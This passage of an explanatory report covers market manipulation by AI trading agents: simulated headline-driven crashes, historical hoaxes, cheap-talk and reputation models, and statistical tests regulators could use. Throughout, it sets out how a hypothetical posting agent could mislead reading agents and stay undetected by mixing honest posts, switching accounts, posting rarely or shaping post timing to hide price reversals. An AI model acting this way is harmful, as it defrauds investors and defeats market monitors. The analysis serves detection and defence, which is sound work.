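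A second study by Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), estimates how many readers a false headline would need to cause a crash. They asked three 2026 models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, how they would trade an existing position in various situations. All three sold everything after one fake headline. The researchers then placed agents that traded according to these answers in a simulated market, each starting with 300 shares at about $100. They defined a crash as a fall to at least 5% below the share's true value within the hour.

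The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs when 100 agents followed the DeepSeek model's answers, 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. Two hundred agents own a total of 60,000 shares. In the same market, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. But the agents each sold in a single order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes, before other traders could buy the shares.

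The estimate also depends heavily on when the agents act. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them, though 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

In one run with 400 agents, the price fell from $100 to about $91 and recovered within minutes. A posting agent that shorted 1,000 shares at $100 and bought them back at $95 would make $5,000, compared with $20 in the original round trip. It would have to buy them back quickly, before the price recovered. Wang and Saxena note that a short seller could profit this way, but their headline came from a script, and no agent in the simulation learned to write it.

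### False news in real markets

False reports have long moved real prices. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion within three minutes.

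The 2013 episode, often cited as a case of a tweet misleading trading programs, shows that the market as a whole reacts to a false report from a trusted account. It does not show how strongly automated readers react, because human traders could see the same tweet. Some trading programs were certainly reading Twitter by then, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many took part. The episode also does not show whether automated readers would respond to an unknown account.

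On 7 April 2025, US shares jumped within minutes on a false report that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and fell back when the White House denied it. Two days later the president announced such a pause. An automated reader that had learned from the false report to distrust news of a pause would have been wrong to distrust the real announcement.

Wang and Saxena tested how current models handle such reports by replaying several old hoaxes to the three models in their simulation. All three sold after the Emulex release, and 200 agents following any one of them crashed the simulated market in 92% of runs. The DeepSeek and Google models also sold after the 2013 tweet and a later false report about the Pentagon, but the OpenAI model held both times. It may be better at detecting false reports, or it may have recognised these two famous hoaxes from its training data,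 in which case it would do worse on a new one.

Some people trade ahead of the false news they publish. An account of research on false stock articles (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) describes a case in which people bet against shares in the property company Farmland Partners before a report they backed came out. This is the same scheme as the posting agent's, except that people both published and read the report. Other people publish false articles to get clicks, support a cause or provoke investors for fun. A feed therefore contains false reports that nobody is trading on, and a reading agent can lose money to them even if nobody targeted it.

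### How many automated readers there are

Until recently, most language-model traders were research projects. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September. They estimate that 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of those accounts, would be enough to cause a crash in a market five times as deep as their simulated one.

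The comparison favors the attacker because it assumes that all 1,500 agents own the same stock, read the same headline and follow the same model's judgement. The number of accounts does not show how many agents read news, how much money they control or whether a person approves their trades. Still, many agents could have similar weaknesses because builders copy a few published designs. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed both checks a news item's source and compares the item with other outlets. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI agents at brokers, including whether the agents might herd.

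None of the real episodes described here is a confirmed case of a learning agent steering another agent through what it reads. People wrote the Emulex release, the 2013 tweet and the Farmland Partners report, and they knew what they were doing. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it has not happened, because traders keep profitable agents private and readers cannot tell from a post whether a person or a program decided to publish it.

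## Would it still pay if the reader learned to distrust the feed?

A reader that keeps losing money on a source should stop using it, and posts that nobody acts on earn the manipulator nothing. The experiments described so far hardly test this, because Byrd's reader followed a fixed rule and most of the language-model traders in the false-news tests kept no record of which sources had misled them. Economists have studied the same problem with human tipsters since the 1980s. In their models, the outcome depends on what the reader knows about the source and on who pays for the deception.

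### What costless messages can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it affects payoffs only through what the receiver does. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The receiver understands how the sender's interests differ from its own and interprets every message accordingly. In their model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

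Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth anything from $15 to $25. An analyst knows the value and wants the reader's estimate to be $1 too high. If the reader believed exact figures, the analyst would add a dollar to each one, so the reader can't trust them. The analyst can credibly convey only whether the value is below or above $18, and the reader then estimates $16.50 or $21.50. If the value is exactly $18, the analyst would like an estimate of $19, which is $2.50 from both, so the analyst gains nothing by lying about which side of $18 the value is on. If the analyst wanted the estimate to be at least $2.50 too high, no such cutoff would exist and the reader would learn nothing.

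A posting agent that owns shares benefits when the reader's estimate of their value is as high as possible, whatever their true value. A reader that had learned this would ignore the agent's posts about value. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls this a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages do not depend on the sender's information and the receiver's actions do not depend on the messages. A learning agent would have trouble escaping it, since training cannot improve posts that the reader ignores.

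The reader usually doesn't know what the source wants, and a self-interested post can still be informative. If the agent buys an asset only when its forecast is favourable, and then praises what it bought, the reader can infer the forecast from its praise.

### Trust in a source that might be honest

A reader unsure about a source can judge it by its past accuracy. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) showed that a source can gain from building a reputation through accurate information, and described when it gains from using that reputation to deceive. If honest sources never made mistakes, a single false message would reveal that its source was dishonest.

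Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, assume instead that even an honest source has imperfect information. A wrong message could then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can move prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. But in their model, where the source can announce only good or bad prospects, an opportunist's reputation disappears in the long run unless the source might at some point turn honest, according to Law (2021) in *Optimal Noise in Asset-Price Manipulation*.

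A simple calculation shows how long this can take. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a source is honest. An honest source's messages are right 70% of the time and an opportunist's 50%. After $r$ right messages and $w$ wrong ones, the probability that the source is honest is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.7^{r}\times0.3^{w}}{0.9\times0.7^{r}\times0.3^{w}+0.1\times0.5^{\,r+w}}.$$

Each right message multiplies the reader's odds that the feed is honest by 1.4, and each wrong one by 0.6. Under the table's assumptions, half the messages are right, and the reader's purchase starts at the 300 shares of the original round trip and shrinks in proportion to its trust.

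| Messages so far | Trust | Chance the next message is right | Shares the reader buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 68% | 300 |
| 10 | 79% | 66% | 263 |
| 20 | 61% | 62% | 204 |
| 40 | 22% | 54% | 72 |
| 80 | 1% | 50% | 3 |

The posting agent broke even when the reader bought 100 shares, which corresponds to 30% trust. Trust fell to that level after about 35 messages, after which the scheme no longer paid. By then the agent had earned roughly $400 in total, more than half of the $700 it would have earned from the same 35 round trips against a reader that never learned.

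### How a source can stay trusted

An agent that can open new accounts can replace each one before its reputation runs out. If it switched accounts after every ten posts and the reader gave each new account 90% trust, it would earn about $18.50 per post indefinitely. The reader could prevent this by starting new accounts at 30% trust, but an honest newcomer that is right 70% of the time would then need about 37 messages, on average, to reach 90%. An attacker can avoid that wait by hijacking a trusted account, as happened with the false Associated Press tweet of 2013.

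Accurate posts also preserve trust. With these numbers, trust holds steady if a source is right about 60% of the time. An agent whose sincere posts are right 70% of the time could post at random almost half the time without losing its reputation. It could also be accurate when it holds few shares and misleading when it holds many. Counting right and wrong messages would not reveal this pattern.

An opportunist is harder to detect when the reader pools posts without regard to author, as Byrd's reader did. If an opportunist writes one post in ten, the feed is right 68% of the time instead of 70%. By the two-standard-error guide, detecting that drop takes about 2,100 posts, while detecting the opportunist from its own posts takes about 21. Even a reader that noticed the drop would have little reason to abandon a feed that is right 68% of the time.

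Comparing a source with other authors can also keep it honest. Sette (2007) modelled stock analysts with a conflict of interest and found that they report truthfully more often when neutral analysts cover the same stock. In data on newly listed companies, analysts working for the bank that led the share sale were more optimistic when no outside analyst covered the company. A reading agent could make the same comparison, but only if it tracks who wrote what.

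### Rumours that pay the people who follow them

*Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) describes a model in which the followers profit, whereas the objection assumes that the reader loses money. An investor in the model has real information but can't afford to trade much on it, so she spreads an imprecise rumour. The followers' buying sometimes pushes the price too high, and she then trades a second time, against them.

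Suppose a share trades at $20 and is equally likely to be worth anything from $18 to $22. An investor learns that it is worth $20.40, buys one share and spreads a rumour that it is worth more than $20. Her followers don't know how much more, so their buying raises the price to $21, the average of the possible values above $20. She then sells her share and shorts another, both at $21, and buys the second one back at $20.40 once the true value is known. She makes $1.60, compared with $0.40 if she had kept quiet. The rumour was true, and across many such rumours, followers who buy below $21 make money. People who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, lose money.

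Gelsomini (2024), in *On the Profitability of Rumors*, disputes how general this result is. When random rumours circulate alongside informed ones, followers trust them all less, the price moves less, and trading costs can wipe out the gain. Under Gelsomini's condition, if trading in the example costs ten cents a share, spreading rumours cannot pay once fewer than 15% of them are informed. At half a cent, the cost in the earlier round trip, the threshold is below 1%. Random rumours are therefore a better defence in thinly traded shares, where trading is expensive, than in heavily traded ones.

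Law reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because the source can exaggerate by any amount instead of choosing between "good" and "bad". Readers know how noisy the messages are on average and respond less to them, but still use them because they contain some information. Law shows this only for chosen parameter values. The readers' gains also come from investors who ignore the source, so they shrink as more people follow it.

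These results depend on the source having useful information. Byrd's agent did poorly on prices it had not trained on, so its opinions would probably have been of little use to a reader. But its posts cost the reader almost nothing, since nearly all of the extra profit came from the recorded orders. If posts do work that way, a reader that learned from its own losses would have almost no losses to learn from.

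Short-term traders might also have an honest reason to post. According to HEC Paris' *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors*, an account of research by Daniel Schmidt, they may spread true rumours so that the price reflects their information sooner. An agent with no information to share would not have this reason.

### Which side learns first

The posting agent also has to learn, and its early posts are random, so a reader that scores its sources would start to distrust the account before the agent had learned to mislead anyone. In the trust example, the scheme stops being profitable after about 35 posts, but the agent needs about 100 round trips to detect a $20 gain. An agent that started from scratch against this reader would probably fail.

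A reader that tracks its profits and losses can learn to distrust the feed much faster than one that counts right and wrong messages. In the original round trip it lost ten cents a share, about the size of ordinary price noise, so its average loss would be two standard errors from zero after four such round trips.

But this loss shrinks when the posting agent trades less, because the reader's loss per share depends on how much the posting agent buys. The posting agent's own gain per share depends on how much the reader buys. The next table keeps the reader's purchase at 300 shares and leaves out the reader's own spread.

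| Shares the posting agent trades | Its profit | Round trips it needs to detect this | Reader's loss | Round trips the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 | 100 | $30 | 4 |
| 200 | $4 | 100 | $6 | 100 |
| 100 | $2 | 100 | $3 | 400 |

An agent that trades fewer than 200 shares can therefore learn the scheme before the reader notices the cost. It earns less each time, though it could recover some of the difference by misleading many readers at once.

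### Senders that practise on learners

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* studies senders that add irrelevant numbers to a learner's observations. When one version of the sender updated its policy during the learner's training, much as a posting agent would in a live market, the learner eventually ignored the numbers.

Another version of the sender kept its policy fixed while each learner trained and changed it only between learners. It still held learners back, because its training scored messages by their effect on a learner's whole development. Even for the simple task of balancing a pole, the sender trained against about 8.4 million learners, which took two hours on four graphics processors.

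The same method could also prepare a learner for later control. While a program learned to move a simulated robot arm, the sender's messages taught it a false association. After training, the sender used new messages to steer the arm to a target it chose, almost as well as if it had controlled the arm directly, although the sender had never practised on that program.

In a market, the equivalent would be to post accurate information while a reader trains and mislead it afterwards. An agent can't replay a real market millions of times, but its developer could let it practise on copies of a reader whose design is public. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment's designers gave the sender goals that conflicted with the learner's, and because its messages had no bearing on the task, whereas a post can contain real news. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* also proves that such messages can at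 most slow a learner that is guaranteed to find the best policy, but neural networks generally have no such guarantee.

### Fixed models, retrained models and notes

An operator may retrain its reader every night, every few months or never. Between updates, the reader behaves like Byrd's fixed reader. At the earlier pace of 195 round trips a day, a posting agent could earn about $3,900 before a reader's first overnight update, compared with about $400 in total from the reader that revised its trust after every post. By then, the agent would also have nearly twice the 100 examples it needs to detect its profit.

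Retraining the reader can even strengthen its trust in a misleading source. In the round trip, the reader's own purchase raised the price from $20.10 to $20.13 just after the post. If the training data include only the next price movement, the post counts as a correct prediction. Scoring each post on the profit from the completed trade would avoid this mistake.

A language model can adapt without retraining if it keeps notes. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran simulated markets with agents built on fourteen language models. Each agent kept two text files, one for plans and one for lessons such as past errors, and reread them in later rounds. The agents received prices, trading volumes and their own results but no posts from other traders, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned to distrust a source. Their price forecasts relied heavily on recent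 returns. If such agents also relied heavily on a source's recent posts when judging it, a few good posts might outweigh a bad record.

### When the manipulation would return

A reader that learns to distrust a feed can later learn to trust it again. Suppose it gives a pooled feed less weight after a run of losses. Trading on misleading posts then no longer earns enough to cover the spread, so the posting agent stops or moves to another market. The feed's record improves, the reader gives it more weight, and the scheme becomes profitable again. This cycle would be most likely if the reader judged sources by recent results. Keeping a permanent record of each account would prevent it, unless the agent returned under a new name.

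In Law's model, one very large exaggeration can earn more than a series of small ones because the reader's trust doesn't change immediately. An agent might exploit this delay, but Law leaves open when the source should exaggerate and how quickly trust recovers afterwards. A posting agent would have to learn both from rare events, which is much harder than learning to praise whatever it owns.

Byrd's proposed follow-up, in which the reader learns when to use the feed, could measure these cycles. It would need to run long enough for the reader to lose trust and regain it, and include enough honest posts that the reader would earn less by ignoring the feed. Without those posts, the reader could learn to ignore the feed entirely, and the experiment would make the problem look easier to solve than it is.

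## What could market data reveal, with and without the posts?

A reader can protect itself by scoring its sources, but this doesn't help anyone else find the posting agent. An exchange or regulator that suspects manipulation starts with prices and trading volumes, and may also be able to collect the posts, which can shorten the search from months to a day.

### Two markets with the same volatility

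Regulators often watch volatility and the frequency of large losses. Both are marginal statistics, meaning that they ignore the order in which returns (percentage changes in price over one period) occurred. Aldridge proves that such measures cannot distinguish between two very different markets.

In the first market, traders herd, buying after the price rises and selling after it falls. In the other, they trade against the last move, as arbitrageurs do. Both markets follow the rule

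$$r_t=b\,\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t-1})+e_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the return, $\mathrm{sgn}$ is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall, and $e_t$ is random news with standard deviation $s$. The strength of the traders' reaction is $b$, which is positive for herding and negative for arbitrage.

Rises and falls are equally common, so in either market half the returns centre on $+b$ and half on $-b$. Changing the sign of $b$ only swaps the two halves. The two markets therefore have the same volatility, the same share of large losses and, if they have the same number of traders, the same turnover. They differ only in the order of their returns, which might run +, +, +, −, −, − in the herding market and +, −, +, −, +, − in the arbitrage market. When traders' reactions are as strong as the news, falls come in runs averaging 6.3 periods under herding and 1.2 under arbitrage. When reactions are a tenth as strong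 as the news, the averages are 2.2 and 1.9.

Serial statistics depend on the order of returns, so they can tell the markets apart. Autocorrelation, the correlation between each return and the one before it, has the same sign as $b$. A simpler statistic is the share of moves in the same direction as the previous move. When $b/s$ is 0.1, that share is 54% under herding and 46% under arbitrage.

### How many returns the test needs

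Aldridge proves that counting these agreements identifies the sign of $b$, with a chance of error no greater than $\delta$, once the number of returns reaches

$$9\left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

No test of any kind can do this with fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}.$$

Both formulas contain the square of $s/b$ because, as with the earlier round trips, averaging reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of observations. For $b/s$ of 0.1 and a 5% error, the formulas give bounds of about 2,700 and 80 returns, and the true requirement lies between them. Calculating the error directly gives about 420 returns for the counting test and 270 for the best possible test, which also uses the size of each return. A trading day has 390 one-minute returns, so either test needs roughly a day of data.

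An investigator could use the result to identify the feedback in a market, but not who caused it. Programs that follow price trends would produce the same pattern as readers of a feed that praises whatever has just risen. Examining traders one at a time could also mislead the investigator. In Aldridge's model, a herding trader sells as the price falls, so its own losing streaks last at most two periods, but adding more such traders lengthens the market's losing streaks.

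Herding is also easy to detect because the traders in this model react to the last price move, which anyone with price data can see. When traders react to posts instead, an investigator who has only prices can't see what they are reacting to.

### Posts that push the price and fade

A simple model shows how much this matters. It is not Aldridge's, and it leaves out the posting agent's own trades. Suppose an account publishes one post a minute, favourable ($M=1$) or unfavourable ($M=-1$) at random. The readers' orders push the price by $b$ in the direction of the post, and the push disappears one minute later:

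$$r_t=bM_t-bM_{t-1}+e_t.$$

An investigator who has the posts can multiply each return by the sign of that minute's post and average the results. The average should be close to $b$, with a standard error of about $s/\sqrt{n}$. If $b/s$ is 0.1, the effect reaches two standard errors after about 400 returns.

Without the posts, the only trace is that each push is followed by a reversal, which makes the autocorrelation slightly negative:

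$$\rho=-\frac{b^2}{s^2+2b^2}\approx-0.0098.$$

The standard error of an autocorrelation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting this one takes about 41,600 returns. The table repeats the calculation for other strengths, using one-minute returns and counting only trading hours.

| Push relative to noise (b/s) | Returns needed with posts | Time | Returns needed with prices only | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
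| 0.42 | 22 | 22 minutes | 230 | 4 hours |
| 0.2 | 100 | 2 hours | 2,900 | 7 days |
| 0.1 | 400 | 1 day | 41,600 | 107 days |
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 4 days | 646,000 | 6.6 years |

Halving the push makes the search four times as long with the posts and about sixteen times as long without them. The two differ because the autocorrelation depends on $b^2$, which shrinks faster than $b$.

The top row roughly matches the original round trip, in which the reader's 300 shares moved the price by three cents. If the ten cents of noise in that example built up over two minutes, the noise is about seven cents a minute. A scheme this strong, repeated every minute, would show up in prices within a day. But an investigator would struggle to interpret the pattern, because the posting agent's own purchase and sale moved the price ten cents up and ten cents down, and any trader who buys and sells quickly produces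 the same pattern without posting anything.

An agent can make itself much harder to find by posting less often. If it posts in one minute out of ten, an investigator with the posts still needs about 400 of them, which takes ten trading days. An investigator with only prices would need about 41 years of data.

If the push never reverses, the investigator can't detect it from autocorrelation, however much data they collect. The posts would still raise the variance of returns by about 1%, but nobody knows what the variance would have been without them. An investigator who has the posts can still detect the push, because the average return in the minute of a post is still $b$, which takes about 400 such returns to find.

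Some posting patterns can also hide a reversal. An agent that keeps its shares for several minutes would probably repeat its tone, so consecutive pushes would go the same way and offset the reversals. If half of each push reverses and consecutive posts agree in tone 75% of the time, the two effects cancel exactly and the returns have no autocorrelation at any delay.

### Why real prices take longer

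These figures assume that the noise is equally strong in every minute, but real markets have calm and volatile periods. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) examined about 17,240 hourly returns for each of three cryptocurrencies. They calculated the variance ratio, which is the variance of two-hour returns divided by twice the variance of one-hour returns. This ratio equals one plus the correlation between consecutive hourly returns, so a ratio of one means that one hour's return does not linearly predict the next.

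The ratios were between 1.010 and 1.017. With constant volatility, a ratio of 1.017 from that much data would be 2.2 standard errors above one. In the test Aldridge and colleagues used, which allows for changing volatility, no ratio was more than 1.3 standard errors above one. This comparison suggests that real data need roughly three to eight times as many returns to give the precision expected under constant volatility. If one-minute share prices behaved similarly, the 107 trading days in the table would increase to between one and three and a half years.

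An investigator who has the posts largely avoids this problem. If the tone of the posts is random, a minute with large price swings is as likely to coincide with praise as with criticism, so changing volatility does not make the average less precise.

The cryptocurrency data also contain a pattern that could be mistaken for herding under Aldridge's theory. Hours in which the price fell by more than 2% came in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, longer than the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if such hours were independent. The returns barely predicted one another, however, and Aldridge and colleagues attribute the runs to volatile hours tending to follow volatile hours, which the theory assumes does not happen.

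The choice of price also affects the measured autocorrelation. Trades alternate between the bid and the ask, so the last traded price bounces up and down even when the share's value is steady. With the spread and noise of the original round trip, this bounce alone gives an autocorrelation of about −0.005, half of what the investigator is looking for. Using the midpoint between the bid and the ask avoids most of the bounce.

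### Measuring what happens after a post

Once an investigator has the posts, the natural method is an event study, which economists use to measure how announcements affect share prices. It compares the return around each event with the return the share would probably have had otherwise. A common way to estimate the latter is to fit a line relating the share's past returns to the market's. The abnormal return is whatever the line leaves unexplained:

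$$AR_t=R_t-(a+cR_{m,t}).$$

Here $R_t$ is the share's return, $R_{m,t}$ is the market's, and $a$ and $c$ come from data before the event. The investigator averages the abnormal returns over many events so that unrelated movements cancel, adds up the averages over the chosen window, and compares the total with its standard error.

Ranco, Aleksovski and colleagues applied this method in *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) to 1.5 million tweets about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones. They found 260 days on which the number of tweets about a company jumped to more than three times its usual level. Over the following days, share prices moved by about 1% to 2% in the direction of the tweets' tone. The effect was smaller but still significant after they removed days around earnings announcements. People could still have been tweeting in reaction to other news, so the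 study shows that the tweets carried information, but not that they moved prices.

The window for measuring a post's effect on the price has to be narrow, because a posting agent buys just before it posts. In the original round trip, measuring from before the agent's purchase would attribute a 13-cent rise to the post, which caused only three cents of it.

Ordinary news can leave a pattern similar to that of a pump and dump, with a price rise followed by a fall. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, studied 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks. The average price move in the direction of the news was 2.8 times as large at the end of the publication day as it was twenty trading days later. Much of this apparent reversal was not a response to the news, since stocks with neutral coverage, which served as a placebo, also drifted down relative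 to the market.

After subtracting this drift, Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that prices kept moving in the same direction after news about earnings and other figures but reversed after softer stories, such as those about product launches. A fall after a vague, enthusiastic post is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. An investigator could use the placebo method to compare an account's favourable posts with its neutral ones.

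The results also show how easily an investigator can reverse cause and effect. For earnings news, prices had already moved 1.41% in the direction of the article over the six days ending on publication day. Counting only the first report of each story reduced this to 1.02%, because many later articles described earlier price moves.

### When event studies go wrong

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, conclude that event studies are reliable over short periods if the timing of events is random, but can be badly wrong if the timing depends on market conditions. They re-examined a study of banks' political connections in the 2008 crisis, when the market moved by more than 6% on several of the days studied. The large effect found in the original study disappeared when they compared the firms with a portfolio built to match their earlier returns.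 A posting agent chooses when to post, so its timing is unlikely to be random. If it tends to post during price rises that would have continued anyway, an event study will wrongly count the rest of the rise as an effect of the posts.

Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, describe two ways an event study can overstate its certainty. Returns are often more volatile around an event, so a standard error estimated from ordinary days is too small. Events that happen together are also not independent. Suppose an account publishes 400 posts in 20 batches, each covering 20 related stocks at once, and the abnormal returns within a batch have a correlation of 0.2. The 400 posts then give about as much information as 83 independent ones.

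An investigator also has to know which post to treat as the event. Roberts (2025) reports in *Fortune* that the false tariff report of 7 April 2025 lifted the S&P 500 by more than 7%. A timeline from Michigan Public (2025) puts cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at about 10:12. An account with more than 850,000 followers posted the claim about a minute later, after dozens of other accounts had shared it. Reuters then repeated it, citing CNBC. An investigator who started an event study at the large account's post would find that part of the rise came before it, and might wrongly conclude that the posts had merely followed the market.

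### Trading volume

A post that makes people trade should increase volume, even if some readers buy while others sell and the price doesn't change. An investigator can look for this by dividing a period's volume by the stock's usual volume. This method assumes that nothing else raised volume in that period.

Large daily spikes in trading volume are too common to be much use alone for detecting manipulation. In *Sources and Nonlinearity of High Volume Return Premium* (2025), 2.68% of 2.75 million daily observations from 2020 to 2024 had more than five times the normal volume. An alarm set at that threshold would go off about 80 times a day in a market with 3,000 stocks. If one stock-day in a thousand involved manipulation, fewer than 4% of alarms would indicate manipulation, even if the alarm caught every case.

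A small scheme might not set off the alarm. In the original round trip, the two agents together trade 2,600 shares, about a quarter of 1% of daily volume in a stock that trades a million shares a day. Volume in the minutes after a post is more informative. The same stock trades about 2,600 shares in an average minute, so the reader's 300 shares would add about 12% to one minute's volume.

Ranco and colleagues found that the number of tweets about a company helped predict the size of its next price move, in either direction, for 10 of the 30 companies they studied. Attention and trading tend to rise together, so an investigator should compare a suspicious post with other posts that attracted as much attention.

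### Which came first

Event studies need distinct events, but a busy account may post all day. A lead-lag regression uses every period instead. It predicts each return from the tone of posts in the same period and several earlier ones:

$$r_t=a+c_0M_t+c_1M_{t-1}+c_2M_{t-2}+\dots+e_t.$$

In the model above, $c_0$ would be $b$ and $c_1$ would be $-b$, so the regression would show both the push and its reversal. An investigator who expected this pattern could test for both at once with only about 200 returns. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to tone and that nothing else moves posts and prices together.

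Running the regression backwards can also test whether returns predict posts. Ranco and colleagues did this with a Granger test, described below, and found that the tone of tweets helped to predict returns for 3 of the 30 companies, while returns helped to predict tone for 10. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce three or more successes about 19% of the time, so only the second result is persuasive. *A Sentiment Analysis Approach to the Prediction of Market Volatility* (2020) similarly found that falling prices in the British FTSE 100 index seemed to cause gloomy text, but not the reverse. Most posts follow the market, so an account whose posts reliably lead it would be unusual and worth investigating.

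Granger causality turns "leading" into a precise test by comparing two forecasts of the next return. One uses only past returns, and the other uses past returns and past posts. The posts "Granger-cause" returns if adding them makes the forecast errors smaller. The usual measure of strength is

$$F=\ln\frac{\text{error variance without posts}}{\text{error variance with posts}}.$$

Elvira (2026) points out in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that the name "Granger causality" can mislead, because the test detects prediction, not the mechanism behind it.

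In the model above, $F$ is about 0.01, and detection again takes about 400 returns. But the test would detect only the reversal, because the push comes in the same minute as the post and the forecast uses only earlier minutes. If the push were permanent, the test would detect nothing, even with the posts. Elvira describes a stronger version that includes the current period, but it can't show whether the post or the price move came first within that minute. Data recorded every second would be better, if the timestamps are accurate.

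Errors in measuring tone also hide real links. In one of Elvira's simulations, Granger tests on 500 observations found every true link when the measurements were exact and 38% of them at the highest noise level. If a classifier gets the direction of one post in five wrong, the measured effect in the model shrinks to 60% of its true size, and an investigator needs about 1,100 returns to detect it instead of 400.

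### Transfer entropy

A regression could miss the reading agent described earlier that buys on praise in a calm market and sells on praise after a sharp rise, because the two responses may cancel. Transfer entropy can find such a link because it does not assume that effects are proportional. It measures how much past posts reduce uncertainty about the next return, beyond what past returns already reveal:

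$$T=I(r_{t+1};\,\text{past posts}\mid\text{past returns}).$$

Here $I$ is the information, usually in bits, that the posts and the next return share. *Information Flows?* (2015) gives an extreme example in which one series by itself is useless for predicting another, but predicts it perfectly when combined with the other's past. The transfer entropy is one bit, but the paper questions whether that bit passes from one series to the other, since neither series alone contains it.

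*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that the two measures differ only by a factor of two when the series are Gaussian. So transfer entropy is worth using only when the investigator expects a more complicated response, and it needs much more data to find one.

*Transfer entropy for finite data* (Kirkley, 2025) shows that the usual estimate is also positive even when the series are unrelated. Suppose an investigator with 400 returns sorts them into five sizes and sorts posts into three tones. Unrelated series would then give an average estimate of about 0.07 bits, ten times the 0.007 bits that the posts in the model actually provide. The standard remedy is to shuffle the posts many times, recalculate the measure for each shuffle and see whether the real order gives an unusually high value. Kirkley proposes a corrected measure that avoids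 the shuffling by subtracting the extra information needed to describe a more complicated relationship.

Searching many accounts makes false links more likely. Kirkley tested every pairing of 18 air-quality stations in Hong Kong and found 93 significant links with the usual 5% threshold, but only 32 after adjusting for the number of tests. If an investigator tested 10,000 harmless accounts against one stock, about 500 would appear linked to it at the 5% threshold. With a threshold strict enough to prevent this, the model would require about 2,100 returns instead of 400, or more than five trading days of data.

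An agent could also escape notice by posting in line with recent prices. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) shows that correlation between two series reduces both measures. If the tone of posts has a correlation of 0.7 with the last return, only about half of the variation in tone is new information. A weak effect then looks about half as large as it is, even though the posts would still move the reader just as much.

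The findings can also depend on whether an investigator collects news or social media posts. *Do News and Social Media Tell the Same Story?* (2026) used transfer entropy to trace how sentiment about US technology companies spread from one company to another, and found different patterns in the two sources. An investigator who collects only headlines could miss a link that appears in posts.

### News that moves both

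With all these methods, a shared cause can look like influence. Suppose news about a company breaks at 10:00. An account posts about it at 10:01, and slower investors who have never seen the account buy at 10:02. If this happens regularly, the account's posts will predict returns one minute later. A lead-lag regression, a Granger test and transfer entropy would all show a link, although deleting the posts would not change the returns.

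Collecting more data makes the false link more statistically significant. If the slower investors' buying is a tenth as strong as the noise, the link reaches two standard errors after 400 posts and twenty after 40,000. With the sample sizes given earlier, an investigator can therefore be confident that posts predict prices, but not that posts move them.

The remedy is to include the news in the forecast. In this example, someone who knew what had happened at 10:00 would learn nothing more about 10:02 from the post. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) applies the same idea to networks. It finds that transfer entropy infers many false links unless the calculation accounts for the other series. But investigators can include only the news they have recorded with the correct time. An agent that reads a court filing or a foreign news site before everyone else would look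 as though it were moving the market. Elvira notes that some newer methods can flag links that may come from a hidden cause, though they can't identify the cause.

Even when posts do move prices, the link can also be hard to trace because public price data do not show who bought. If the posts made one program buy, and its buying moved the price, an investigator would see only posts followed by a price change and could not tell whether one large reader or a thousand small ones had responded. A real effect would not prove manipulation either, since honest recommendations move prices too.

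## Can a monitor tell manipulation from honest opinion?

Honest analysts also move prices and own shares they recommend, so a monitor at an exchange, broker or regulator needs more than these two facts to identify a manipulator.

A monitor can best detect manipulation by comparing what an author writes with how it trades. An honest author's holdings should not affect its tone once the monitor has controlled for what the author knows about the company. A manipulator's holdings still affect its tone after that adjustment, and the manipulator reverses its position once readers have traded.

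### Tone, holdings and information

Two hypothetical agents post about the same share. Each agent's forecast is favourable half the time. When the forecast is favourable, the agent owns the share 80% of the time and is short the other 20%. When it is unfavourable, the proportions swap. The honest agent praises the share whenever its forecast is favourable, while the manipulator does so whenever it owns the share.

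| Situation | Honest agent's posts that praise | Manipulator's posts that praise |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the share | 80% | 100% |
| Is short | 20% | 0% |
| Owns it, favourable forecast | 100% | 100% |
| Is short, favourable forecast | 100% | 0% |
| Owns it, unfavourable forecast | 0% | 100% |
| Is short, unfavourable forecast | 0% | 0% |

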